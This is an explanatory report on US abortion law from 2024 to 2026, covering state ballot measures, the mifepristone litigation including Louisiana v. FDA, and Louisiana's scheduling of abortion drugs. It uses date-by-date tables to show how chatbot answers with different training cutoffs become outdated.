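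South Dakota's measure would have let the state regulate abortion in the second trimester only in ways reasonably related to the woman's physical health, according to Ballotpedia. In the third trimester, the state could have banned abortion except to preserve her life and health. Voters rejected the measure, and the state's ban remained in effect.

In Nevada, 64% of voters approved Question 6, but that did not amend the constitution. Citizen-proposed amendments there must win two consecutive general elections, so the measure had to go back to voters in 2026. Abortion was already legal under a statute that voters had endorsed in a 1990 referendum, and the legislature cannot change that statute without another public vote.

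Published counts differ depending on how they treat Nevada and Nebraska. Guarnieri and Leaphart (2024), in *Abortion Rights Ballot Measures Win in 7 out of 10 US States*, counted Nevada as a win for abortion rights, which is accurate as an election result. KFF's *Abortion on the 2026 Ballot* (2026) counts twelve states that had passed abortion initiatives since 2022. *Abortion Law in America Today*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, a research group that opposes abortion, lists ten states with "abortion protection amendments".

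The difference of two probably comes from Nebraska, whose amendment restricts abortion, and Nevada, whose amendment still needed a second vote. In 2025, a chatbot should have answered "six" when asked how many states had added abortion rights to their constitutions as a result of the 2024 election, although "seven" appeared in accurate headlines.

### Arizona

Arizona had two conflicting abortion laws. The older one dated from 1864, when Arizona was a territory, and banned abortion except to save the woman's life. The newer one, which the governor signed in March 2022, set a limit of 15 weeks. A trial judge revived the 1864 ban in September 2022, and an appeals court suspended that ruling two weeks later. That December, the appeals court ruled that doctors could follow the 15-week law.

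On April 9, 2024, the Arizona Supreme Court held in *Planned Parenthood Arizona v. Mayes* that the state could enforce its 1864 abortion ban. But the court delayed enforcement, and further delays lasted until the legislature's repeal took effect. The ban was therefore never in effect in 2024, and the limit remained 15 weeks until late November.

The table below follows one question: "How far into pregnancy is abortion legal in Arizona?" The last column gives the answer to expect from a model whose information is correct up to and including the previous event, with nothing later. These answers are illustrative and were not recorded from real chatbots.

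| Date and event | Correct answer that day | Model whose knowledge stopped one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2024: the state supreme court upholds the 1864 ban but delays enforcement | 15 weeks, though a near-total ban may soon replace that limit | "15 weeks." The limit is right, but the warning is missing |
| May 2, 2024: the governor signs a repeal of the 1864 ban | 15 weeks, though the ban could still begin before the repeal does | "15 weeks, but a near-total ban may soon replace that limit." The repeal is missing |
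| September 14, 2024: the repeal takes effect | 15 weeks, and the 1864 ban is gone | "15 weeks, but the 1864 ban could still begin before its repeal." The limit is right and the warning is stale |
| November 5, 2024: voters approve Proposition 139 | 15 weeks, until the governor proclaims the result | "15 weeks." The limit is right |
| November 25, 2024: the governor proclaims the result | Viability, though the 15-week law is still in the code | "15 weeks, until the amendment takes effect." Stale |
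| March 5, 2025: a judge permanently blocks the 15-week law | Viability, and the state may not enforce the 15-week law | "Viability, but no court has ruled on the 15-week law." The limit is right and the status is stale |

A model whose training data lacked only the latest change in Arizona's abortion law, and which interpreted that data correctly, would have given the wrong limit only after November 25, 2024. Misinterpreting the last event in the data would have been more dangerous. Training data ending in mid-April 2024 would include the state supreme court's revival of the 1864 ban but not the ban's repeal. If a model trained on that data answered that Arizona banned nearly all abortions, it would have been wrong on every day of 2024.

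A model whose training data ends in mid-November could make the opposite error. Voters had approved a right to abortion until viability, and the model might describe that right as law up to 20 days before it took effect.

The difference between the last two rows matters more to doctors than to most patients. Proposition 139 overrode the 15-week law but did not repeal it. Providers sued in December 2024, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the case continued. A doctor who asked in January 2025 whether the state could prosecute her for an abortion at 17 weeks needed to know about both the amendment and that agreement. From March 5, she could rely on an injunction.

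### Missouri

Missouri's 2024 amendment also took effect before any court had ruled on the older laws. But Missouri had more of those laws, and some could close a clinic without banning abortion. Planned Parenthood challenged the ban and more than 30 other regulations, according to KSHB.

Missouri's near-total ban had been in effect since the day of the *Dobbs* ruling. In a November 2024 opinion, the attorney general, who opposed the amendment, accepted that the state could no longer enforce most of the ban before viability once the amendment took effect. That supports December 5, 2024, as the date the limit changed, although no Missouri clinic could yet offer the newly lawful abortions.

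The next table therefore separates the two questions. It describes what Missouri clinics could offer, excluding emergency care, which remained lawful throughout.

| Date and event | Lawful in Missouri | Available at Missouri clinics | Model whose knowledge stopped one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2024: voters approve Amendment 3 | Medical emergencies only | None | "Banned except in emergencies." Correct |
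| December 5, 2024: the amendment takes effect | Until viability | None | "Banned except in emergencies, until the amendment takes effect." Stale |
| December 20, 2024: a judge blocks the ban and many restrictions, but not the clinic licensing rules | Until viability | None | "Legal until viability, but no court has blocked the ban." Stale on the ban |
| February 14, 2025: the judge blocks the licensing rules | Until viability | Procedures, but no pills | "Legal, but no clinic can offer it." Stale on availability |
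| May 27, 2025: the state supreme court orders the judge to withdraw both injunctions | Until viability under the constitution, with the restrictions enforceable again | None | "Clinics offer procedures." Stale |
| July 3, 2025: the judge issues a new injunction | Until viability | Procedures, but no pills | "Legal, but no clinic can offer it." Stale |
| June 2026: a final ruling reinstates access to medication abortion | Until viability | Procedures, with pills allowed again | "Procedures, but no pills." Stale |
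| November 3, 2026: voters reject a repeal of the amendment | Until viability | No change | "Legal until viability, but a repeal is on the ballot." The limit is right and the warning is stale |

In its May 2025 order, the state supreme court found that Judge Jerri Zhang had applied too lenient a test when she granted the injunctions. She had asked whether the challengers had a fair chance of winning, but a party that wants to block a state law must show that it is likely to win. The court didn't hold that the restrictions were constitutional, though its order is easy to misread that way, and it left the amendment in place. Zhang applied the stricter test in July and blocked the restrictions again.

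After the order, clinics immediately stopped providing abortions and canceled appointments, although the state constitution still protected a right to abortion until viability. The answer "Yes, abortion is legal in Missouri" was legally correct that June, but it would have misled someone deciding whether to book an appointment in Kansas City or drive to another state.

An answer about availability can also change from wrong to right and back, as the answer about North Dakota's ban did. Suppose a model's training data end on January 31, 2025, and it answers from memory that no Missouri clinic can offer abortions. That answer would have been right until mid-February, wrong until May 27, right again until July 3 and wrong after that. Its answer on the legal limit would have been correct throughout those months.

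Access to medication abortion lagged behind access to procedures because a separate state rule required providers of medication abortion to have an approved plan for treating complications. The final ruling followed a ten-day trial in January 2026. "Legal until viability" is still an incomplete description of the law because restrictions remain on how providers perform abortions, according to KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026).

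Availability seems to make a large difference to where people get abortions. More than 11,600 people left Missouri for an abortion in 2025, according to Guttmacher figures in The Pulse of NH's *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming ‘reproductive freedom’* (2026). Clinicians in the state provided 3,550 abortions that year, less than a third as many.

The in-state figure of 3,550 abortions for 2025 probably includes pills that clinicians elsewhere mailed to Missouri under shield laws, which protect a state's providers from other states' legal action over care given to out-of-state patients. The article describes the figure as a 53.5% increase on 2024, which implies about 2,300 abortions in a year when Missouri clinics could offer them only in emergencies. If the 2025 figure does include mailed pills, Missouri clinics provided fewer than 3,550 abortions that year.

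### The votes of November 2026

Four states voted on abortion on November 3, 2026. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) reported three wins for abortion rights, in Missouri, Nevada and Virginia, and one loss, in Idaho. None of the four votes changed a state's abortion limit that day.

Missouri's measure would have repealed the 2024 amendment and banned abortion except in medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies, or within 12 weeks after rape or incest. It would also have added restrictions on gender-affirming care for minors to the constitution. According to unofficial results reported by KSHB, about 55% of voters rejected it, so the right to abortion until viability remains.

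Missourians approved an abortion-rights measure called Amendment 3 in 2024, then rejected a measure to repeal it, also called Amendment 3, in 2026. Both votes favored legal abortion. Answers about Amendment 3 need to give the year, because a model trained on descriptions of the 2024 measure might combine them with a 2026 headline saying that voters rejected Amendment 3, and wrongly report that Missouri voted against abortion rights.

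Further changes are possible in Missouri. Spoerre (2026) reports in *Missourians rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up yet* that Republicans who oppose abortion are looking for other ways to restrict it. Voters also made it harder for lawmakers to overturn measures that citizens have approved.

Idaho's Proposition 1 would have allowed abortion until viability, and afterwards in medical emergencies. When the Associated Press called the result, about 85% of votes had been counted and 55.4% of those were against it (KUNC, *Abortion measure in Idaho defeated as Nevada tally drags on*, 2026). The proposition was an ordinary statute (The New Republic, *3 Out of 4 States With Abortion on Ballot Vote to Increase*, 2026), so the legislature could have amended or repealed it even if it had passed. Its defeat did not affect the August 2026 federal court order on abortions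 needed to protect a patient's health.

Nevada voters approved Question 6 for the second time, with 63.3% in favor in the unofficial count reported by Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada voters approve abortion rights and voter ID constitutional amendments*. Under the state constitution, such an amendment becomes law when the Nevada Supreme Court completes its canvass, the official review of the vote. Focal News' *Clark County Commission Unanimously Certifies 2026 General Election Results* (2026) gave November 24 as the date of the statewide canvass.

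The next table lists answers that were correct in 2024 or 2025 and the date on which each becomes stale.

| State | Answer that was correct in 2024 or 2025 | Stale from |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | "The state bans nearly all abortions." | Not stale because of the vote |
| Idaho | "A measure planned for 2026 could end the ban." | November 3, 2026 |
| Missouri | "The constitution protects abortion until viability." | Not stale |
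| Missouri | "Voters will decide in 2026 whether to repeal the amendment." | November 3, 2026 |
| Nevada | "The amendment still needs a second vote." | November 3, 2026 |
| Nevada | "The state constitution does not protect abortion." | November 24, 2026, if the canvass was on schedule |
| Virginia | "The state constitution has no explicit right to abortion." | January 1, 2027, unless a court intervenes first |

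### Virginia between the vote and January 1

Virginia's amendment had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. It creates a fundamental right to reproductive freedom and lets the state regulate abortion in the third trimester, except where a physician judges that an abortion is needed to protect the patient's life or health or that the fetus is not viable. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the submission to the voters* (2026) sets January 1, 2027, as the effective date if a majority approves the amendment. The unofficial count was 62.87% in favor.

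Some news reports described the right as already in force. Moore's *All three amendments Ok'd*, published shortly after the election, says Virginians "now" have the right to obtain birth control and fertility treatment. A chatbot that searched the web in December 2026 and relied on that article would treat a law that had only been passed as already in effect.

Moore also reports that an abortion late in pregnancy will need the approval of one physician instead of three. The amendment supports that reading by referring to the judgment of "a physician", but it doesn't expressly repeal the rule requiring three. The amendment is "self-executing", so it applies without further legislation. The older rule could therefore remain in the printed code after January 1 even if the state can no longer enforce it.

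A lawsuit could still undo the vote. The Founding Freedoms Law Center, the legal arm of a conservative group that opposes abortion, argues that the ballot question misled voters and that the House clerk failed to send the proposed amendment to local court clerks for posting, as state law required. Potomac Local's *Judge Allows Challenge to Virginia’s Abortion Rights Amendment to Proceed* (2026) reports that the defendants conceded the posting requirement was not met anywhere in the state. According to Woods, in *Judge to decide Dec. 4 if Virginia’s reproductive rights constitutional amendment will*, the parties dispute whether the requirement still applied, because legislators had retroactively repealed it.

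On December 4, 2026, Judge Jack Hurley Jr. refused to stop the State Board of Elections from certifying the result as scheduled on December 7. He also refused to dismiss the case. Virginia voters had approved a redistricting referendum in spring 2026, but the courts struck it down after opponents made a similar argument about procedure.

Hurley found that letting certification go ahead would do the challengers no irreparable harm, because the amendment would be invalid if they won later.

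## Mifepristone in the federal courts

Unlike a ballot measure, which changes abortion law in one state, a federal ruling on mifepristone can change how providers supply the drug in every state at once. The federal rules changed twice in four days in early May 2026. As of late November 2026, they allowed certified prescribers to provide mifepristone by telehealth and certified pharmacies to mail it. A pending appeal and an unfinished FDA review could each end that access.

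### The FDA's conditions since 2000

The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, under conditions now called its Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, later reviewed those conditions. According to the history in the court's *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), at first only doctors could prescribe the drug, patients had to make three in-person visits, and doctors had to report serious harms. In 2016, the FDA cut the visits to one, let nurse practitioners prescribe the drug, and required prescribers to report only deaths.

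In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA stopped enforcing the rule that providers dispense mifepristone in person, which allowed them to send it by mail. The rule stayed in the REMS until January 2023, when the FDA removed it and let certified retail pharmacies dispense the drug. Prescribers still need certification.

A chatbot that tells a user in December 2026 that federal rules require in-person dispensing of mifepristone is describing the 2019 rule. In 2022, the written rule still required in-person dispensing, but the FDA was not enforcing it, so the right answer for that year depends on whether the user is asking about the rule or its enforcement.

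### What the Supreme Court decided in 2024

In 2022, a group of doctors who oppose abortion sued the FDA in Texas, in the case that became *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. They challenged the 2000 approval, the 2016 changes and the 2021 decision to stop enforcing in-person dispensing. A district judge ruled for them, and the Fifth Circuit partly agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2024 because the doctors lacked standing, which is the right to bring a case.

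To have standing in federal court, a party must show an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The doctors argued, among other things, that the FDA's looser rules took their time away from other patients and raised their insurance costs. The Court found the connection between the rules and these harms too speculative. It reasoned that, under the doctors' theory, a doctor could also sue when a federal agency raised a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles an hour.

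KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court did not reach the merits, so the Court did not decide whether mifepristone is safe or whether the FDA's rules are lawful. Saying that "the Supreme Court upheld mifepristone" therefore misstates the ruling. The doctors who brought the case had also sued before the FDA adopted its 2023 rules.

The decision left the rules in place, so supporters of legal abortion could fairly call it a win. But the Court did not settle the question, as "upheld" suggests. Another party with a different injury could raise the same objections, and Louisiana did so in October 2025. The claim that the Court "upheld" the rules was never correct, so it is a misreading of the case, not an outdated answer. A newer training cutoff would not necessarily correct it, since many people have repeated it.

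### Louisiana v. FDA by date

Louisiana and Rosalie Markezich sued the FDA on October 6, 2025, to undo the 2023 change. Markezich alleges that her boyfriend obtained mifepristone by mail and pressured her into taking it. Danco Laboratories and GenBioPro, which make the drug, joined the case on the FDA's side.

The table gives the main events of 2026 and what each meant for federal rules on telehealth.

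| Date | Event | Telehealth under federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Judge David Joseph refuses to suspend the 2023 rules and pauses the case for the FDA's review | Allowed |
| May 1 | The Fifth Circuit suspends the 2023 rules, restoring in-person dispensing | Not allowed in any state |
| May 4 | Justice Samuel Alito temporarily stays the Fifth Circuit's order, until May 11 | Allowed |
| May 11 | Alito extends his stay to May 14 | Allowed |
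| May 14 | The full Supreme Court stays the order while the appeal continues, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Alito dissenting | Allowed |
| September 9 | A new panel of Fifth Circuit judges hears the appeal | Allowed |
| October 7 | The FDA files an update in which it expects to report on its safety study by March 2027 | Allowed |

Judge Joseph and the Fifth Circuit reached opposite results although they agreed on much of the case. Both considered whether Louisiana was likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compared with the harm to others, and what would serve the public interest. Joseph found for Louisiana on the first two points but left the rules in place because he thought the FDA should finish its review, the manufacturers had a large financial interest, and pills would probably keep reaching Louisiana anyway. He also worried that courts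 hearing similar suits would issue conflicting orders.

The Fifth Circuit weighed those interests differently. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louisiana v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, the court held that Louisiana's interest in its abortion laws outweighed the manufacturers' possible losses, and that suspending the 2023 rules would not prevent the FDA from completing its review.

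Joseph paused the case until the FDA finished its review. He expected an update within six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Pill Order Sets Clock on Long-Awaited HHS Safety Study* (2026). KFF describes the order as a six-month pause, so a model that learned only KFF's version might wrongly report that the case resumed in October.

These orders are easy to confuse because a court can stay a lawsuit, an agency's rule or another court's ruling. In April, Joseph stayed the lawsuit at the FDA's request, and telehealth continued. In May, the Fifth Circuit stayed the FDA's rule at Louisiana's request, which ended federal permission for telehealth. Alito then stayed the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which restored permission. A model that associates every stay with the same outcome will misreport at least one of these orders.

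The Supreme Court's May 14 order kept the 2023 rules in effect during the appeal without deciding whether they are lawful. JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026) reported that the Court gave no reasons. Saying that the Court "upheld telehealth" would repeat the mistake people make about the 2024 case, which the Court also resolved without ruling on whether the FDA's actions were lawful.

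### The arguments

Louisiana claims two injuries to establish standing. First, providers in other states mail abortion drugs to its residents, although Louisiana law forbids providing them, with narrow exceptions. According to evidence before the Fifth Circuit, this results in nearly 1,000 abortions a month. Other states' shield laws stop Louisiana from punishing these providers, and New York's governor has refused to extradite one. Second, the state paid $92,000 through Medicaid for emergency care in 2025 for two women with complications from out-of-state mifepristone.

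On the merits, Louisiana argues that the FDA had no sound basis for ending in-person dispensing. The Fifth Circuit thought this argument likely to succeed. In its view, the FDA had relied on a low number of reported harms even though it had stopped requiring prescribers to report most of them. The court also faulted the FDA for relying on studies that the agency itself had called inadequate on their own to establish that dispensing by mail was safe. When the FDA announced its review in September 2025, it acknowledged a "lack of adequate consideration" behind its earlier approvals of the REMS.

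The FDA and the manufacturers answer that Louisiana is suing the wrong party. They argue that shield laws and out-of-state prescribers stop a state from making or enforcing its own criminal law, and that the FDA's regulation of drugs does not. They also call the link to Medicaid costs too remote, since a patient could collect mifepristone in another state, return home and have the same complications. If those costs were enough, in their view, a state could challenge almost any federal policy that might send someone to a hospital.

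The manufacturers also point out that federal law still requires them to report harms they know about. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in the earlier case because manufacturers have no direct contact with patients and little ability to track what happens to them.

KFF's account of the 2023 decision is more favorable to the FDA. KFF reports that the agency reviewed published studies, reports from the pandemic and more than five years of data on harms, and found "no new safety concerns" from ending in-person dispensing. In its *State of Louisiana v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the ACLU, which supports abortion rights, cites more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies in support of the drug's safety.

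Under President Trump, the FDA has opposed Louisiana's attempt to suspend the 2023 rules, but it has not defended the reasoning behind them. In July 2026, the agency and mifepristone's manufacturers told the Fifth Circuit that restoring in-person dispensing would "threaten chaos", according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*.

The finding that Louisiana would probably win is weaker evidence than it seems because the FDA did not defend its decision on the merits. The judges were also ruling at an early stage, on whether the agency had justified that decision. No court in this case has held a trial on whether telehealth prescribing is safe, so a chatbot should not cite the May 1 order as proof that it is dangerous.

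### One question on four dates

The next table compares two hypothetical models' answers to the question "Do federal rules allow mifepristone by telehealth?" across the two changes. One model answers "Yes" from training data that end in 2025. The other has information about the May 1 order but nothing later, and answers "No".

| Date in 2026 | Correct answer | Model with data to 2025: "Yes" | Model that learned only the May 1 order: "No" |
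|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Yes | Correct | Not applicable, because the order did not exist |
| May 2 | No | Stale | Correct |
| May 5 | Yes, at least until May 11 | Correct | Stale |
| May 15 | Yes, while the appeal continues | Correct | Stale |

The older model is right on three of the four dates. Its answer was out of date for about three days, from Friday afternoon, when the Fifth Circuit entered its order, until Monday, when Alito stayed the order. The newer model's "No" was correct for those three days but still wrong in late November.

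Models are released months after their training cutoff, so any "No" from such a model would have been wrong for every user. The newer model's training data are more recent than the older one's, but they happen to end in the middle of a dispute.

A chatbot that searches the web can make the same error if it finds an article from that weekend. Even an updated page can mislead it. KFF added the May 14 order to the top of its explainer, but a passage near the end still describes Alito's stay as running until May 11. Reed Smith, a law firm, wrote that providers "can now only prescribe mifepristone in-person" and then described the Supreme Court's stay. A chatbot that extracted only the opening lines would miss the stay.

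"No" was the best short answer on May 2, but a provider asking that weekend also needed to know that the rule had changed and that nobody knew whether the FDA would enforce it. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana, et al* (2026), Alito argued that the Fifth Circuit's order was unlikely to affect the manufacturers soon, because the FDA had declined to enforce in-person dispensing from 2021 to 2023 and had shown no plan to start. GenBioPro, by contrast, had argued that the order caused immediate confusion over urgent medical decisions.

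The two models' one-word answers also don't show where any mistake came from. A chatbot that answers "No" in December 2026 may have learned about the rule that applied before 2021 or about the order of May 1. A tester could ask the model when the rule began and which court or agency imposed it. An answer that mentions Louisiana's lawsuit would suggest that the model has recent but incomplete information.

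The answer also depends on whether a user asks about mifepristone specifically or about abortion pills in general. "Can I get abortion pills by telehealth?" covers misoprostol, which the Fifth Circuit's May 1 order did not restrict, so a chatbot that took the order to mean the end of all telehealth abortion would have been wrong even on May 2. KFF expected some providers to switch to misoprostol alone if they could no longer mail mifepristone. It puts the effectiveness of misoprostol alone at about 80% to 100%, depending on the regimen and the stage of pregnancy, compared with 91.9% to 99.7% for the two drugs together. Misoprostol alone can also cause more pain and bleeding.

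### The appeal and the FDA's review

A different panel from the one that ruled for Louisiana in May heard the appeal on September 9. *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit* (Mckendry, 2026) reported that the judges pressed the state on whether it could legally blame the FDA for pills that other people mail. Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* also described tough questions about standing. Judges sometimes question a side closely and then rule for it, so the hearing is weak evidence of the outcome. News coverage through late November 2026 reported no decision.

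CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year angers abortion rights* explains that a Fifth Circuit ruling for Louisiana would not immediately restore in-person dispensing. The stay of May 14 lasts through the appeal and any timely request for the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the Court refuses, the stay ends automatically. If the Court agrees, the stay lasts until it sends its judgment to the lower court. A chatbot that reads a headline about such a ruling would need to check whether the stay still applies before telling a user that telehealth has ended.

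The FDA could also change the rules itself. In its October 7 filing, the agency said it expected to complete its study by mid-December and a report on the findings by March 2027. The Pathway's *FDA delays abortion pill safety study results, retaining telehealth prescriptions* (2026) puts the number of women in the study at 100,000. The FDA is also searching a database of injuries and side effects for unknown safety problems, and reviewing the REMS. It will finish this work before deciding whether to change the rules. A chatbot answer that new restrictions "take effect in March 2027" would confuse the expected date of a report with the date of a change in the law.

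Both sides criticize the review. Evan Lenow of the Southern Baptist Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, which opposes abortion, called the delay political. The ACLU says the review stems from a discredited report that distorts mifepristone's safety record. In November, Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America urged senators to delay confirming Heidi Overton, Trump's nominee to lead the FDA, until the administration committed to restoring in-person dispensing. IBTimes UK's *Anti-Abortion Group Urges Senate To Delay Trump's FDA Pick* points out that this demand did not change the rules.

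### Federal permission and state bans

State bans apply even when a provider meets every condition in the REMS. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes*, GenBioPro argued that the FDA's rules override West Virginia's near-total ban. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia, Virginia, North Carolina and two other states, disagreed and affirmed the dismissal of the case in July 2025.

A patient in Colorado and a patient in Louisiana might each ask whether a provider may lawfully mail her mifepristone for an abortion. Both are eight weeks pregnant, and neither qualifies for an exception to a ban.

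| Date in 2026 | Colorado patient | Louisiana patient |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Yes | No, under state law |
| May 2 | No, under federal rules | No, under state law |
| May 5 | Yes | No, under state law |
| May 15 | Yes | No, under state law |

Louisiana sued to protect its abortion ban. The May 1 order it won changed what was legal in Colorado but had no such effect in Louisiana. A chatbot that treated the order as affecting only Louisiana residents would have misled patients in states where abortion is legal.

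Pills still reach patients in states that restrict them, which the table does not show. According to KFF, about 55% of telehealth medication abortions in June 2025 were provided to people in states with abortion bans or telemedicine bans. Texas and Louisiana have tried to prosecute or fine providers in New York and California, but shield laws have blocked them. Those laws do not make the abortion lawful where the patient lives. An accurate answer for the Louisiana patient has to distinguish what the FDA permits, what Louisiana prohibits, and what the provider's home state will help Louisiana punish.

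States have also passed laws aimed at the drugs. Since July 1, 2026, Mississippi has made it illegal to manufacture, distribute, dispense or prescribe abortion medication, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Louisiana classifies mifepristone and misoprostol as controlled substances. Both laws apply whether or not the FDA allows telehealth prescribing.

### Other pending suits

Other lawsuits seek to tighten or loosen the rules on mifepristone. The table gives the latest available status of each lawsuit and the date of that status.

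| Case | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Suit by Missouri, Idaho and Kansas | Undo the FDA's approval or its later changes | Pending, May 2026 |
| Suits by Florida and Texas | Undo the FDA's approval or its later changes | Paused during the FDA's review, October 2026 |
| *Whole Woman's Health Alliance v. FDA* | Remove the REMS entirely | Pending, May 2026, with the providers who sued opposing a pause |
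| *Purcell v. Kennedy* | Loosen the REMS | A federal court in Hawaii ordered the FDA in October 2025 to consider evidence it had allegedly overlooked |
| *Bryant v. Stein* | Block North Carolina restrictions that go beyond the FDA's | Argued in the Fourth Circuit, October 28, 2026 |

Court rulings against the FDA on mifepristone can have opposite implications. In *Purcell*, the judge faulted the FDA for failing to justify the restrictions it kept in 2023. In Louisiana's case, the Fifth Circuit thought the FDA had probably failed to justify the restriction it removed that year. In July 2025, a federal court in Washington State upheld the 2023 changes. A chatbot summarizing this litigation has to say which rule was in dispute as well as who won.

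*Bryant* raises a narrower question than the West Virginia case. A doctor argues that North Carolina may not impose some of its restrictions because the FDA considered them and chose not to adopt them. *4th Circ. Judge Wary of NC Abortion Drug Law Challenge* (McKay, 2026) reports that one judge at the October argument cited cases that treat federal rules as a "floor and not a ceiling". On that view, a state may add its own conditions.

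### The Comstock Act

Louisiana also claims that the FDA broke the Comstock Act by allowing mifepristone to be mailed, an argument that does not depend on the FDA's evidence. The Act, an anti-obscenity law from 1873, prohibits mailing any drug "for producing abortion", and a related provision covers private delivery companies. The manufacturers replied that Louisiana had not plausibly alleged that adopting the 2023 rules violated the Act.

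Thomas accepted the Comstock argument in his dissent on May 14. He wrote that shipping mifepristone for use in abortions is a crime, so the manufacturers could not ask the Court to protect the profits they make from it. No other justice joined his dissent, and a dissent does not make law. Alito dissented separately on the ground that the manufacturers had not shown irreparable harm.

In December 2022, the Justice Department read the Act more narrowly, concluding that it does not prohibit mailing abortion drugs when the sender does not intend the recipient to use them unlawfully. The same pills can treat a miscarriage, or end a pregnancy in a state where abortion is legal, so mailing them would not by itself prove a crime. New York et al. (2026) cited that opinion in a brief supporting the manufacturers.

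The Comstock Act is still in the federal code, but its application to mifepristone is disputed, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the question. A model could therefore give a wrong answer by quoting either the statute or the dissent as settled law. The claim "The Comstock Act bans mailing abortion pills" presents Thomas's reading as undisputed, while "The Comstock Act does not apply to abortion pills" goes further than the Justice Department did.

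After Trump's election in 2024, opponents of abortion began pressing his administration to enforce the Act, according to Mother Jones' *Battered by the midterms, abortion foes turn the screws on the GOP* (2026). Enforcement could affect abortion pills in states where abortion is legal, and the Justice Department could attempt it without a new statute or a change to the REMS.

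## Louisiana's scheduling of mifepristone and misoprostol

Louisiana made mifepristone and misoprostol controlled substances through Act 246, which took effect on October 1, 2024, a year before the state sued the FDA. As of April 2026, no other state had scheduled the two drugs.

### What the Act requires

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 276* (2024), which became Act 246, adds any preparation with a "detectable quantity" of mifepristone or misoprostol to the state's Schedule IV. Drugs on that schedule, such as Valium and Xanax, have accepted medical uses but also some potential for abuse or dependence.

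Doctors may still prescribe both drugs for lawful purposes, such as treating a miscarriage. The prescription must include a diagnosis or a diagnosis code, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The Misclassification of Misoprostol and Mifepristone as Controlled Substances* (2025). Each prescription also goes into the state's monitoring database for controlled substances, and hospitals must store the drugs securely. The Lens' *Louisiana locked up misoprostol a year ago* notes that some doctors' offices and small rural hospitals cannot keep these drugs because they cannot stock controlled substances.

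Possessing either drug without a valid prescription carries one to five years in prison, and a court may add a fine of up to $5,000. The Act exempts a pregnant woman who has the drugs "for her own consumption". Read literally, the exemption does not cover a friend who holds the pills for her, or a woman who keeps some in case she becomes pregnant.

Secondary sources can get the penalty wrong. The New Orleans Health Department's *Evaluating the Impact of Act 246 of the 2024 Louisiana Legislative Session* (2025) lists the penalty as prison, a fine "or both", which implies that a court could impose only a fine. The statute does not allow a fine alone for possession. A chatbot that retrieved the city's report instead of the statute would probably repeat the mistake.

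### Supporters and critics

Senator Thomas Pressly introduced the bill after his sister's husband gave her abortion drugs without her knowledge. The Senate unanimously passed the original version, which dealt only with that conduct. The final Act makes it a crime to give a pregnant woman an abortion-inducing drug without her knowledge or consent, with the intent to cause an abortion. The usual penalty is five to ten years in prison, a fine of $10,000 to $75,000, or both, and the penalties increase after three months of pregnancy.

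Pressly added the scheduling provision at a House committee hearing without publishing the amendment beforehand. Nearly 300 medical professionals later objected in a letter, but the legislature passed the amended bill and the governor signed it on May 24, 2024.

Louisiana Right to Life's *Act 246* (2024) argues that people are abusing the pills and that scheduling helps keep them from "predators and minors." The American College of Medical Toxicology's *Mifepristone and Misoprostol are Not Controlled Dangerous Substances* (2024) opposes the change. Critics of the Act point out that neither drug causes dependence or has a pattern of recreational use.

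Supporters of the scheduling use "abuse" to mean giving the drugs to another person without consent, while toxicologists use it to mean misusing a drug oneself. A person who orders pills by mail to give secretly to a partner never deals with a Louisiana pharmacy, so diagnosis codes and locked cabinets would not stop them. The penalty for possession could still apply before they used the pills.

Doctors' most urgent objection is that locked storage could delay emergency treatment with misoprostol, which helps control heavy bleeding after birth. Before the Act, some hospitals kept the drug on emergency carts or in delivery rooms, according to WRKF (2024). National safety guidance recommends keeping hemorrhage drugs in a kit for immediate use.

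### Measured effects

The best available comparison of hospital practice before and after the Act found no drop in misoprostol use. *Effect of Misoprostol Reclassification as a Schedule IV Drug on Postpartum Hemorrhage Management* (Suner, Howard and colleagues, 2026) examined deliveries in a large regional health system from July 2024 to January 2025. In 748 of them, 380 before the Act took effect and 368 after, the patient lost more than a liter of blood.

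The table compares the periods before and after the Act. A relative risk of 1 means no change, and a figure above 1 means the treatment or outcome became more common.

| Treatment or outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misoprostol | 1.02 | 0.88–1.18 |
| Tranexamic acid, which helps blood clot | 1.19 | 1.03–1.38 |
| Transfusion | 1.03 | 0.85–1.26 |
| Severe complications or death | 0.86 | 0.57–1.29 |
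| Intensive care | 0.91 | 0.51–1.65 |

Only tranexamic acid showed a statistically significant change. Doctors may have turned to it because misoprostol was harder to reach, but the result could also be due to chance. Suner and colleagues reported nine such comparisons. If these were independent and the Act had no effect, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

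The study, a conference abstract, measured whether patients received misoprostol but not how long it took to arrive. The interval for intensive care includes both a large increase and a large decrease. A large health system may also have been better prepared for the change than a small hospital.

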